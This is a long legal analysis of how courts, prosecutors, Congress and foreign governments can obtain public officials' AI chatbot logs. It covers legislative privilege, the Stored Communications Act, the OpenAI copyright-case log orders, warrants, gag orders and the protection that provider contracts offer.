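The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement, so a member's protection can depend on where prosecutors apply for a warrant. In Perry's case, the FBI got the warrant to seize and copy his phone from a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit. It then sought a second warrant in Washington to read the copy, so Perry was covered by the Rayburn rule. If the FBI had sought the second warrant in Pennsylvania, Perry would have had to argue against the Fattah decision.

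Under the Third Circuit's rule, prosecutors who read an aide's chat about a bill could not show it to a jury in the member's trial. But they would know which witnesses to call, which other documents to look for and what the member planned to do in committee. For a legislator investigating the Justice Department, revealing those plans could matter more than the trial.

### Demands that members did not hear about

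The right to object before the government reads a log is of little use to a member who does not know the log has been requested. Apple told Representatives Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell in 2021 that it had given the Justice Department records of their accounts three years earlier. In December 2024 the department's inspector general reported that prosecutors looking for the sources of news leaks in 2017 and 2018 had demanded records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff from phone and technology companies. The records showed whom people had contacted and when, but not the content of messages. Prosecutors had obtained court orders forbidding the companies to tell their customers. The applications for those orders did not mention that the records belonged to members of Congress or their staff, and without that information a judge is unlikely to consider the Speech or Debate Clause.

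Something similar happened to eight Republican senators, including Tuberville. In 2023, special counsel Jack Smith's team, which was investigating the attempt to overturn the 2020 election, obtained their call records for the days around the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The senators learned of it in October 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley released an FBI document, according to NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators’ Abilities to Sue*. PBS News' *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government* identifies Verizon as the company that handed over the records. AT&T questioned the legal basis for a similar demand, and prosecutors did not pursue it. In both episodes, only the company had the chance to object.

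Investigators would learn far more from a chat log than from a list of calls, because the log records what the member or aide was thinking. The legal standard for obtaining message content is higher than for call records, and courts might also give the Speech or Debate Clause more weight when investigators want content. Even so, the member needs to learn of the demand in time to object. That is less likely when staff use personal accounts, because neither chamber has a contract with the provider for those accounts and the provider may not realise that the customer works for Congress.

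### The law on Senate data

Senators have some help from 2 U.S.C. 6628. For less than three months, the statute required providers to notify Senate offices when somebody demanded their data, and it is often described as though it still does. Congress added that requirement in November 2025, after the disclosure about the call records, in the spending law that ended a 43-day government shutdown. The same provision let senators sue the government for at least $500,000 over past and future violations. The Washington Times (2025) reported that five of the eight senators said they would not use it.

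Members of the House were angry that senators had voted themselves a right to damages. In January 2026 the House voted 427–0 to attach a repeal to a spending package, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026), and the repeal became law on February 3. Most objections were about the money. For example, *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law*, from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office, calls the provision a "cash grab" and does not mention notice. But Congress repealed the whole provision, including the duty to notify.

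PolicyRisk's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms* gives the current text of the statute, most of which dates from 2020. No court order or statute can stop a provider from telling a Senate office about a legal demand for the office's data, but the provider is not required to tell it. If the office or its provider promptly asks a court to intervene, the court must quash or modify any demand that would require a provider to disclose the office's data. The statute also treats the office as still possessing its data, whoever stores it. A litigant should therefore have to ask the senator for the data, and the senator can then raise the Speech or Debate Clause.

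The statute protects some information that the Speech or Debate Clause does not. It defines "Senate data" as any electronic information of a Senate office, whether or not it concerns legislation. A senator's press strategy, which the clause would not cover after the Perry ruling, could still be safe from a subpoena to the provider. However, the office has to act promptly on a demand it may not know about.

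Whether this covers chatbots depends on definitions borrowed from federal wiretapping and stored-communications law. The statute applies to companies that provide an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service". The second term means offering computer storage or processing to the public over a network, which fairly describes ChatGPT, since it processes what users type and stores the result. An opponent would argue that a company whose product writes its own replies is doing more than processing data for a customer. Copilot Chat logs are the most likely to be protected because they are kept in the Senate's own Microsoft email system, and email is plainly covered. If courts decide that chatbots fall outside the Stored Communications Act, as the Milbank lawyers think likely for consumer versions, senators using ChatGPT or Gemini could lose this statute's protection too.

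A second difficulty is that the duty to quash may not cover the AI companies whose services Senate staff use. It applies to demands directed to a "provider for a Senate office", meaning one "directly commissioned or used by" that office. The statute has a separate term for companies whose services an office gets through the Senate's sergeant at arms, which is how staff get ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini. These companies may warn the office of a demand, but it is not clear that a court must quash it. The better reading is probably that an office whose staff type into ChatGPT every day "uses" it directly, but a senator might have to litigate the point while prosecutors seek the logs.

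Protection for personal accounts is even less certain. The November 2025 amendments expressly covered senators acting in a personal capacity or through their campaigns, and the repeal removed those words. A senator could argue that official work typed into a personal Claude account is still the office's data, since the statute counts employees as part of a Senate office. The statute does not cover the House, so a representative could not invoke it.

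### State legislators

State legislators' weaker protection in federal court rests partly on Tenney v. Brandhove (1951). William Brandhove had sued members of a California legislative committee, claiming that they had called him to a hearing to intimidate him. The Supreme Court held that state legislators are immune from civil suits over their legislative activity, whatever their motives.

State legislators' immunity does not keep their work out of a federal criminal trial. In United States v. Gillock (1980), prosecutors charged a Tennessee state senator, Edgar Gillock, with taking money to use his office to benefit others, including by introducing legislation. The Supreme Court let them use his legislative acts as evidence, reasoning that excluding those acts would hinder the enforcement of federal criminal law with little benefit to state lawmaking. A state senator's prompts about a bill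 could therefore be evidence at a federal bribery trial, but a US senator's could not.

In civil cases, legislators often hold evidence that someone else wants without being defendants themselves. Most disputes over this evidence concern voting rules and district maps, because plaintiffs who claim that legislators discriminated by race have to prove what the legislators intended. Many trial judges weigh the need for the evidence against the harm that disclosure would do to legislators' candour. The Fifth, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits have been considerably more protective, so the result depends heavily on the state.

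Courts also disagree about whether privilege covers legislators' work with outsiders, which could matter for prompts sent to a private company. In Rodriguez v. Pataki, a 2003 dispute over New York's districts, a federal judge wrote that "no one could seriously claim privilege" if legislators held a session with lobbyists to mark up a bill. In Baldus v. Brennan, a challenge to Wisconsin's maps, a three-judge court held in 2011 that the legislature had waived its privilege to the extent it relied on outside experts as consultants. Under that approach, a legislator who asks ChatGPT which precincts to move between two districts could also waive privilege, because the legislator is asking an outsider for the same kind of help.

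The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in 2023, in a case about a Texas voting law. It held that legislators had not waived the privilege by sharing documents with outsiders who were involved in the legislative process. The Eighth Circuit ruled similarly that year in a case about North Dakota's districts, reasoning that talking to constituents and advocacy groups is a normal part of legislating. The Supreme Court later vacated the North Dakota ruling because the dispute had become moot, so it is no longer binding, though other judges may still find its reasoning persuasive. Under either decision, a legislator would have a strong claim to privilege for a prompt written to prepare a map, even if the provider counts as an outsider.

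Even a court that follows the Wisconsin ruling might accept that a model is a tool. Legislators have drawn maps with commercial software for decades, and using it is not usually thought to amount to hiring a consultant. That comparison is strongest when a legislator asks the model to add up populations or check that a district is contiguous, and weaker when the legislator asks for advice on which voters to move and why. Plaintiffs would most want to read the requests for advice, since these may record the purpose they have to prove.

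Many state legislatures have no rules on AI, according to the Post, and some have few staff. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the newspaper that she uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. A legislator elsewhere could ask an aide to compare two versions of a bill, and few judges would say that the question waived the privilege. If a court treats the AI provider as an outside consultant, a legislator who can't afford an aide gets less protection when asking a chatbot the same question. The court would then have to decide whether the privilege should depend on a legislature's budget.

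## How could someone compel a provider to hand over logs?

Prosecutors can compel a provider to hand over chat logs by getting a search warrant, and they are doing so more often. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes no exception for civil subpoenas, so a litigant in a civil case will probably fail if the Act covers chatbots. No court seems to have squarely decided whether it does. Congressional committees and foreign governments have their own ways to seek logs. Most people who want an official's chats will not need to go to the provider, because the agency or the official has a copy.

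### Asking the agency or searching the phone

A litigant normally starts with a written request to the agency. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and it controls a document if it has a legal right to get it from whoever holds it. The agency usually has 30 days to respond. It lists any documents it withholds, with reasons, in a privilege log. An entry for an email can show that a lawyer sent it, but a chat has no recipients, so its entry has to explain what connects it to legal advice. If the opponent disputes a privilege claim, the judge may read the chat privately before ruling, as Dorfman did in Tate Group.

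Ernest Flagg was suing Detroit over its investigation of his mother's murder, and he wanted text messages that officials had sent on city pagers. The pager company still had them, but the city argued that the Stored Communications Act barred their release. In Flagg v. City of Detroit (2008), a federal judge held that the Act restricts providers, not the parties to a lawsuit. The city controlled the messages because it had a contract with the company and could ask for them, so the judge ordered the city to authorise their release. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots, concluding that anyone who can log in and export a chat history controls it.

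An agency clearly controls the logs in its own Copilot or ChatGPT Enterprise accounts. Its control over logs in an employee's personal account is less clear, and courts differ on when an employer must collect them. A litigant can avoid that dispute by subpoenaing the official, who is not a service provider and so cannot rely on the Stored Communications Act.

Police often get chats without going to the provider. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) that chats often reach criminal cases because people agree to let officers look through their phones. A student in Missouri did so in September 2025, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had smashed up cars in a campus car park. The article, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, also reports that a Washington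 Post review found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect.

A tyre salesman's former employer sued him in Michigan, and the salesman's lawyer volunteered a full search of the salesman's devices. The employer found a chat in which the salesman had asked whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. In August 2026 the judge ordered the salesman to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

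Agents likewise took Heppner's Claude documents from devices in his home. An official who unlocks a phone for an investigator may expose the agency's legal advice along with personal chats. The agency can still claim privilege afterwards, since the official usually has no authority to waive it, but someone will already have read the advice.

### Civil subpoenas to the provider

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act forbids covered providers from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies. The exceptions include consent, emergencies and disclosures under section 2703, which sets out how government investigators can compel a provider. Because neither section mentions civil subpoenas, courts have generally held that they can't be used to compel providers to disclose contents, and have quashed such subpoenas to email companies.

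The ban covers only contents, so a provider may give a private litigant other records, such as the name on an account and the times of its sessions. A vendor suing an agency might therefore establish that an official logged in to ChatGPT the night before the agency cancelled its contract, without learning what the official typed.

The Act covers only electronic communication services, such as email, and remote computing services, which in 1986 meant running payrolls and storing files for customers on large shared computers. A company that provides neither would have to answer an ordinary subpoena like any other business.

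Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that chatbot companies fall into at least one category and perhaps both. She writes that courts have for more than 20 years treated what passes between a person's browser and a website as an electronic communication, although only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents, and a prompt is much like a search query. She cites the surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue that the Act's history supports the same reading even where no second person receives the message. Panellists in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that many chatbots fall into both categories. *Colorado Lawyer* agrees but notes that no reported decision addresses a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot.

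Opponents have a good argument that the Stored Communications Act does not protect chats in consumer accounts. Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121* explains that the Act's rule for remote computing services protects material only if the provider holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to use the contents for anything else. A company that trains its models on users' chats has that authority. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning when it ruled that the Act did not protect users' messages on Snap and Meta's services, because both companies could use the contents for their own business. The companies took the case to the state's supreme court. MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025) reports their argument that every other court to consider the question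 had held that the Act bars subpoenas for users' messages.

If judges adopt the appeals court's reading, a personal ChatGPT account with training switched on could lose the Act's protection, while an agency account under a contract that forbids training would probably keep it. That outcome would fit the Milbank lawyers' doubts about consumer chatbots. The better argument for covering both accounts is that Congress wanted people to trust new services and, according to Lawfare, deliberately made the 1986 definitions broad for that reason.

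Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites could also leave users with less protection. The Act lets a provider disclose a communication if the sender or the intended recipient consents. In a 2001 privacy suit against the advertising company DoubleClick, a federal judge in New York held that websites were the intended recipients of what visitors typed into them and could therefore give consent. By that logic, OpenAI could be the intended recipient of a prompt and could disclose it at will. A court may well reject this argument, because the Act would then protect hardly anything typed into a chatbot.

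The two categories also differ on who can consent to disclosure. In Quon v. Arch Wireless (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a pager company broke the law by giving a California city transcripts of a police sergeant's messages, even though the city paid for the service. The court classed the company as a communication service, so only the sender or a recipient could consent. For a remote computing service, the city's consent as subscriber would have been enough. An agency that may need staff chats from a provider should therefore get the staff's written consent when it issues their accounts.

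Even a litigant who thinks the Act does not apply must meet OpenAI's requirements for a subpoena. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas only from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for Northern California, so a litigant elsewhere has to go through a California court first. The subpoena must identify the account, for example by email address, and the time period requested. OpenAI notifies the user, where it can, before disclosing anything. It may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the other side.

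An agency that is a party to a federal lawsuit should learn of a subpoena for chat logs before the provider does, because Rule 45 requires whoever issues it to notify the other parties first. The agency can then file a motion to quash, which asks the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. Recchio used New York's version of this procedure in Assini. Rule 45 requires the judge to quash a subpoena for privileged material if nobody has waived the privilege. When one private company sues another and either subpoenas an official's chats, the agency has no such right to notice and depends on OpenAI or the official to tell it.

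### The OpenAI copyright case

The largest known demand for chat logs came in a lawsuit against the provider. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York, and they wanted its logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

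OpenAI (2025) asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang the next day to reconsider, arguing that the order overrode its commitments to businesses, schools and governments. She refused, but clarified at a May 27 hearing that ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright.

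The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of September 26. The company must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named.

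The publishers wanted to read chats as well as preserve them. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and the dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of these had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. Wang ordered the company to produce them anyway. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even unrelated chats could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, and that Wang relied on three privacy safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the publishers could use the chats.

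Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample for chats involving the publishers and hand over only those. One of his reasons was that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). OpenAI complied, and in March Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

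The preservation order and the sample of 20 million logs covered different accounts. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the accounts subject to the order, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) lists what was excluded from the sample.

| Account | Did OpenAI have to save deleted chats? | Were its chats in the 20 million sample? |
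|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (later Business) | Yes | No |
| API without zero data retention | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention | No | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

If an official deleted a chat from a personal account in June 2025, OpenAI had to keep it, though the official probably thought it would be gone within 30 days. The same applied to a small agency that used a Team plan or whose own software used the API on standard terms. The sample of 20 million chats ended in November 2024, before the order, so it probably left out chats from that period that users had already deleted. In October 2025 OpenAI promised not to give the publishers, "at this time", the deleted chats it had saved. A provider has no chats to keep under zero data retention, but otherwise a court can order it to keep a chat before the deletion takes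 effect, so deleting a chat reduces the risk of disclosure without removing it.

Even with names removed, a lawyer's memo about cancelling a contract would still be legible in the sample, and readers might recognise the agency from the details. Users had little chance to object. Aidan Hunt, a user who tried to join the case in 2025 to oppose the preservation order, was turned down by Wang. An agency whose memo reached the publishers this way would have a strong argument that it had not waived privilege, since a court had compelled someone else to produce the memo.

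Surprisingly, the Stored Communications Act did not do more to prevent this. In 2008 a judge of the same court relied on the Act when he refused to make YouTube give Viacom its users' private videos, even though YouTube was the defendant. According to law firms' accounts, Stein based his ruling on relevance and privacy instead. The ruling does not establish that the Act excludes chatbots, but future litigants will cite it to show that a court can order a provider to produce users' chats in bulk.

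### Warrants and gag orders

Prosecutors need stronger legal process for more revealing information. Under section 2703, they can use a subpoena to get basic account details such as a name, payment method and session times. For other records about the account, they need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. The statute lets them get the contents of some communications without a warrant, but the Sixth Circuit held in United States v. Warshak (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires one for email, and large providers have insisted on warrants for contents ever since.

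The policy for government requests that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January applies this rule to prompts and outputs. Pfefferkorn found xAI's policy more ambiguous, because xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Federal agents have used warrants for both companies. One agent's application for a warrant to OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the government thinks the Act applies, but she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

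Investigators can send a provider a preservation request under section 2703(f) without a judge's approval. OpenAI will then keep the account's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. Meanwhile, they can apply for a warrant. If a magistrate judge finds probable cause, investigators send the warrant to the provider through an online portal and receive the chats.

Investigators do not always need to know whose account they want. With the warrant to OpenAI, they asked the company to find the user who had entered a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn worries that agents will next ask for everyone who typed certain words. In a leak investigation, for example, they might demand every account where someone had pasted a sentence from a confidential memo. OpenAI could refuse, because its policy requires a demand to identify the account unambiguously. Google received similar demands to identify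 every phone near a crime scene. These grew to more than a quarter of its US warrants before it changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

Section 2705 lets a judge forbid a provider to tell the customer about a demand if notice would probably endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these gag orders in 2016, it had received nearly 2,600 in 18 months, and more than two-thirds had no end date. The department responded in 2017 by telling prosecutors not to seek orders longer than a year in most cases. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids notice, and it tells them once a gag order expires.

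Donald Trump lost the chance to claim a privilege in this way. In January 2023 the special counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for Trump's Twitter account, with an order forbidding the company to tell him for 180 days. Twitter objected that Trump should be able to assert executive privilege before prosecutors read his private messages. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company that July and upheld a $350,000 fine for complying late. When the full court declined to rehear the case in January 2024, Judge Rao wrote for four judges that the courts should have dealt with the privilege before the disclosure. Like Twitter, a provider that receives a warrant for an official's chats may suspect that some of them are privileged, but it can't claim the privilege itself.

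Agencies with business accounts are somewhat better protected. In December 2017 the Justice Department advised its prosecutors to seek an organisation's data from the organisation itself rather than its cloud provider, unless doing so would compromise the investigation. Anthropic also asks government agencies to approach the customer first. Neither practice helps if the official under investigation runs the agency or used a personal account, and the department's advice does not bind state prosecutors. Congress gave the Senate stronger protection in 2 U.S.C. 6628, under which no court order can stop a provider from telling the Senate about a demand for its data. Most agencies have no equivalent protection.

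### Sorting out privileged chats after a search

When agents seize material that may be privileged, the Justice Department often uses a filter team, a group of prosecutors and agents who are not working on the case. The team reads the material first and passes on to the investigators only what it considers unprivileged. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a filter team from reviewing a Baltimore law firm's emails, partly because deciding what is privileged is a judge's job and partly because the team might make mistakes in the government's favour. The next year the Eleventh Circuit approved a procedure in which the people claiming the privilege reviewed the material first and the filter team could release nothing without their consent or a court order.

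Chats are harder to filter for legal advice than email because they have no sender or recipient to check against a list of known lawyers. If a programme manager pasted in two paragraphs of advice without the lawyer's name, a search for the names of the agency's lawyers will miss them. If the agency knows about the search, it could tell the team filtering the chats which projects its lawyers had worked on, or ask the judge to review the chats privately or appoint a neutral lawyer to do it. If it learns of the search only when prosecutors file charges, it can ask the court to exclude the advice from evidence and return the copies, but the investigators will already have read it.

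### Congressional subpoenas

A committee that wants a provider's logs issues a subpoena with a deadline, normally signed by the chair. The provider can comply, negotiate, or refuse and risk a contempt vote. The customer has no obvious place to object, because committees have no equivalent of a motion to quash.

The Supreme Court made it harder for customers to challenge a congressional subpoena served on a company that holds their records in Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund (1975). The fund helped run coffeehouses near military bases where soldiers could hear arguments against the Vietnam War. A Senate subcommittee led by James Eastland subpoenaed the fund's account records from its bank, and the fund sued to block the subpoena. The Court held that issuing the subpoena was a legislative act, so the Speech or Debate Clause barred judges from interfering. It would not consider whether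 the senators were trying to punish the fund for its views. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but warned that Congress should not be able to escape review just by serving its subpoena on a third party. A customer who holds its own records can refuse to produce them and raise its objections when Congress tries to punish it, but the fund did not have that option because its bank held the records.

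Customers have since partly solved this problem by suing the company instead of the committee. In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued to stop the software company Salesforce from giving its data to the House committee investigating the Capitol attack. Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed the claims against the House members under the Speech or Debate Clause, but he considered the claims against Salesforce and ruled for the company. An appeals court set that ruling aside after the House committee withdrew the subpoena. Trump's suit in Mazars named his accountants and banks for the same reason. An agency could also sue its provider if the provider told it about the subpoena in time.

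A federal agency has a better precedent from 1976. A House subcommittee had subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the Justice Department asked the company to install national-security wiretaps without warrants. The department sued to stop AT&T from complying. The D.C. Circuit let the case proceed, distinguished Eastland because the dispute was between two branches of the federal government, and pushed both sides to negotiate. A city or state agency could not use that distinction, so Eastland would apply to it almost fully.

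The Stored Communications Act may protect chats from congressional committees more effectively than any privilege does. Under section 2703, only a "governmental entity" can compel a provider to disclose contents, and the Act defines that as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a local government. Congress is not usually called a department or agency, and section 2702 has no exception for its subpoenas, so a covered provider can argue that disclosing the chats would be illegal. A committee might respond that a general statute cannot limit Congress's constitutional power to investigate without saying so, and no court seems to have settled the point. The committee could avoid this dispute by demanding the chats from the agency instead, as the plaintiff in Flagg v. City of Detroit did with the city's pager messages.

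### Demands from abroad

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a covered provider must produce data it possesses or controls wherever it stores it, so moving an agency's chats to a server in Ireland does not put them out of reach of an American warrant. The Second Circuit had held in 2016 that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act did not reach emails Microsoft kept in Dublin, and Congress reversed that result while the case was before the Supreme Court. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the two categories of service in the 1986 Stored Communications Act also decide which companies the CLOUD Act covers. If chatbots fall outside those categories, this part of the law may not apply to them.

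The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to make agreements under which a foreign government can send orders directly to American companies. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The orders must concern serious crime, and they may not intentionally target Americans or anybody in the United States. British police therefore cannot use the agreement to demand an American official's chats. They might still collect some of the official's emails while targeting a British contact, but this is less likely with chats, which usually have only one user.

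Foreign governments normally have to ask the US government to obtain the data under a treaty, which can take months. However, under OpenAI's policy, its US company may sometimes respond directly to foreign legal process if doing so is consistent with US law and human rights standards. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires an order authorised by an Irish judge. Police from other European countries have to go through Ireland.

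Foreign officials who use American models have more reason to worry about the CLOUD Act than American officials do. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. The Act lets a provider challenge an American warrant within 14 days if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but France does not. A French ministry would have to rely on an American judge's willingness to respect foreign law, and a gag order could keep it from learning about the warrant.

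### How often it happens

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the contents of accounts in the first half of 2026. OpenAI reported 13 such requests in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, when it disclosed contents from 84 accounts. Anthropic's figures are much smaller.

| Company and period | Requests for contents | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
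|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (disclosed data for 10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, and neither company reports how many requests concerned public officials. American companies are allowed to report national-security requests only in broad ranges, so OpenAI's total for late 2025 is "0-249". The counts also exclude civil subpoenas and chats that investigators found on a phone or got from an employer, which are probably the most common ways that investigators obtain officials' chats.

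### When the company goes to the police itself

Providers also give chats to the police without a demand. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose contents to the government if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. OpenAI scans chats for signs of danger and passes some to human reviewers, who report a user if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In May 2026 such a report led to the arrest of a Florida man who had told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty. OpenAI declined to tell the Post how many users it had reported.

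AI companies are under pressure to report more users to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a Florida woman who told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office.

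*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses 27 public documents to compare six American companies' rules for disclosing conversations to the state. Only OpenAI limited these disclosures to risks to life or physical safety, and its general privacy policy still allows wider sharing. Anthropic's terms also cover serious harm to property, and Microsoft may report crimes against itself, its staff or its customers. No company disclosed which facts lead it to report someone.

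Most officials will never write anything that looks like a threat, but some do so as part of their jobs. A police analyst might paste an anonymous letter into a personal ChatGPT account and ask whether it is credible, in the same chat as a city lawyer's advice on when officers may search the writer's home. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation before deciding whether to refer a chat, so they would probably realise that the analyst was not making the threats, but they would also have read the lawyer's advice. If they did refer the chat, the city would get no notice and no chance to object. Cheon and colleagues found no company that stated whether it tells users afterwards.

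## How much do contracts and on-premise deployment protect?

Contracts and on-premise deployment can sharply reduce the information an outside company holds, which helps an agency show that it kept its legal advice confidential. They offer little protection when someone requests records from the agency itself. Suppose an agency's deputy general counsel has drafted a privileged memo on whether the agency may cancel a vendor's contract, and wants a model to cut it to two pages. The deputy could use a personal account, the agency's business account, a government cloud service with zero data retention, or a model on the agency's own hardware.

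### A personal account

OpenAI may train on the memo if the deputy uses a personal ChatGPT account and has not opted out. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), deleting the chat does not remove text that the company has already stripped of identifying details for training. If OpenAI negotiates a merger or goes through bankruptcy, it may show users' data to the other parties.

The Milbank lawyers read OpenAI's consumer terms as allowing disclosure at the company's sole discretion. In the current version, updated on September 10, that phrase applies only to the company's judgment that somebody has broken its rules or the law. But OpenAI may also disclose chats to protect its own property or guard against legal liability, so the memo has little more protection than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI notifies the user of a government demand, so the deputy may hear about a warrant when the agency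 does not.

Rakoff relied on similar terms in Heppner, and these terms give an opponent a good argument that the memo has lost its privilege. The agency would answer that the deputy had no authority to waive the privilege, but that is harder to argue if the agency had permitted use of the tool.

A case at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for federal cybersecurity, shows how that can happen. On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a review at the Department of Homeland Security. That account comes from four department officials. CISA confirmed that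 he had used ChatGPT. In an email quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, the agency said he last did so in mid-July 2025 under "an authorised temporary exception", and that it still blocks ChatGPT by default.

Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for a list of the documents and the limits of the permission, and asked whether anyone had requested that OpenAI remove the files. A request in mid-July 2025 might not have achieved much, because the court order in the New York Times case still required OpenAI to keep consumer chats that users had deleted. If any of the documents contained legal advice, CISA could not easily claim that its acting director had used the tool without permission, though it might argue that the permission did not cover sensitive files.

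### A business account

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's services agreement on April 30, 2026. Under it, OpenAI may use a customer's prompts and outputs only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may not train on them unless the customer explicitly agrees. It may share confidential information only with people who need it and have accepted equally strict confidentiality duties. If the law requires disclosure, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, where the law allows. When the agreement ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days unless the law requires keeping it, with an exception for abusive content.

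Some contract clauses are easy to overlook. OpenAI may use customers' feedback without restriction, so the deputy should not quote the memo when complaining about a bad summary. Trial features have not gone through the same security audits as the rest of the service. A federal agency must let OpenAI object before releasing the company's confidential information, such as its audit reports, under FOIA, but this gives OpenAI no say over the release of the agency's prompts. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* counts customers' prompts and outputs as confidential information, and an agency should check that its own contract does the same.

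The remedy for a breach is weak. If OpenAI disclosed the memo in breach of the agreement, its total liability would normally be limited to what the customer had paid it in the previous 12 months, unless it had been grossly negligent or acted deliberately. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, so an agency that paid that price on these terms could normally recover at most $1. But the agency could still fairly say that it had not itself disclosed the memo to anyone else, and courts are reluctant to find that someone waived a privilege through another party's wrongdoing.

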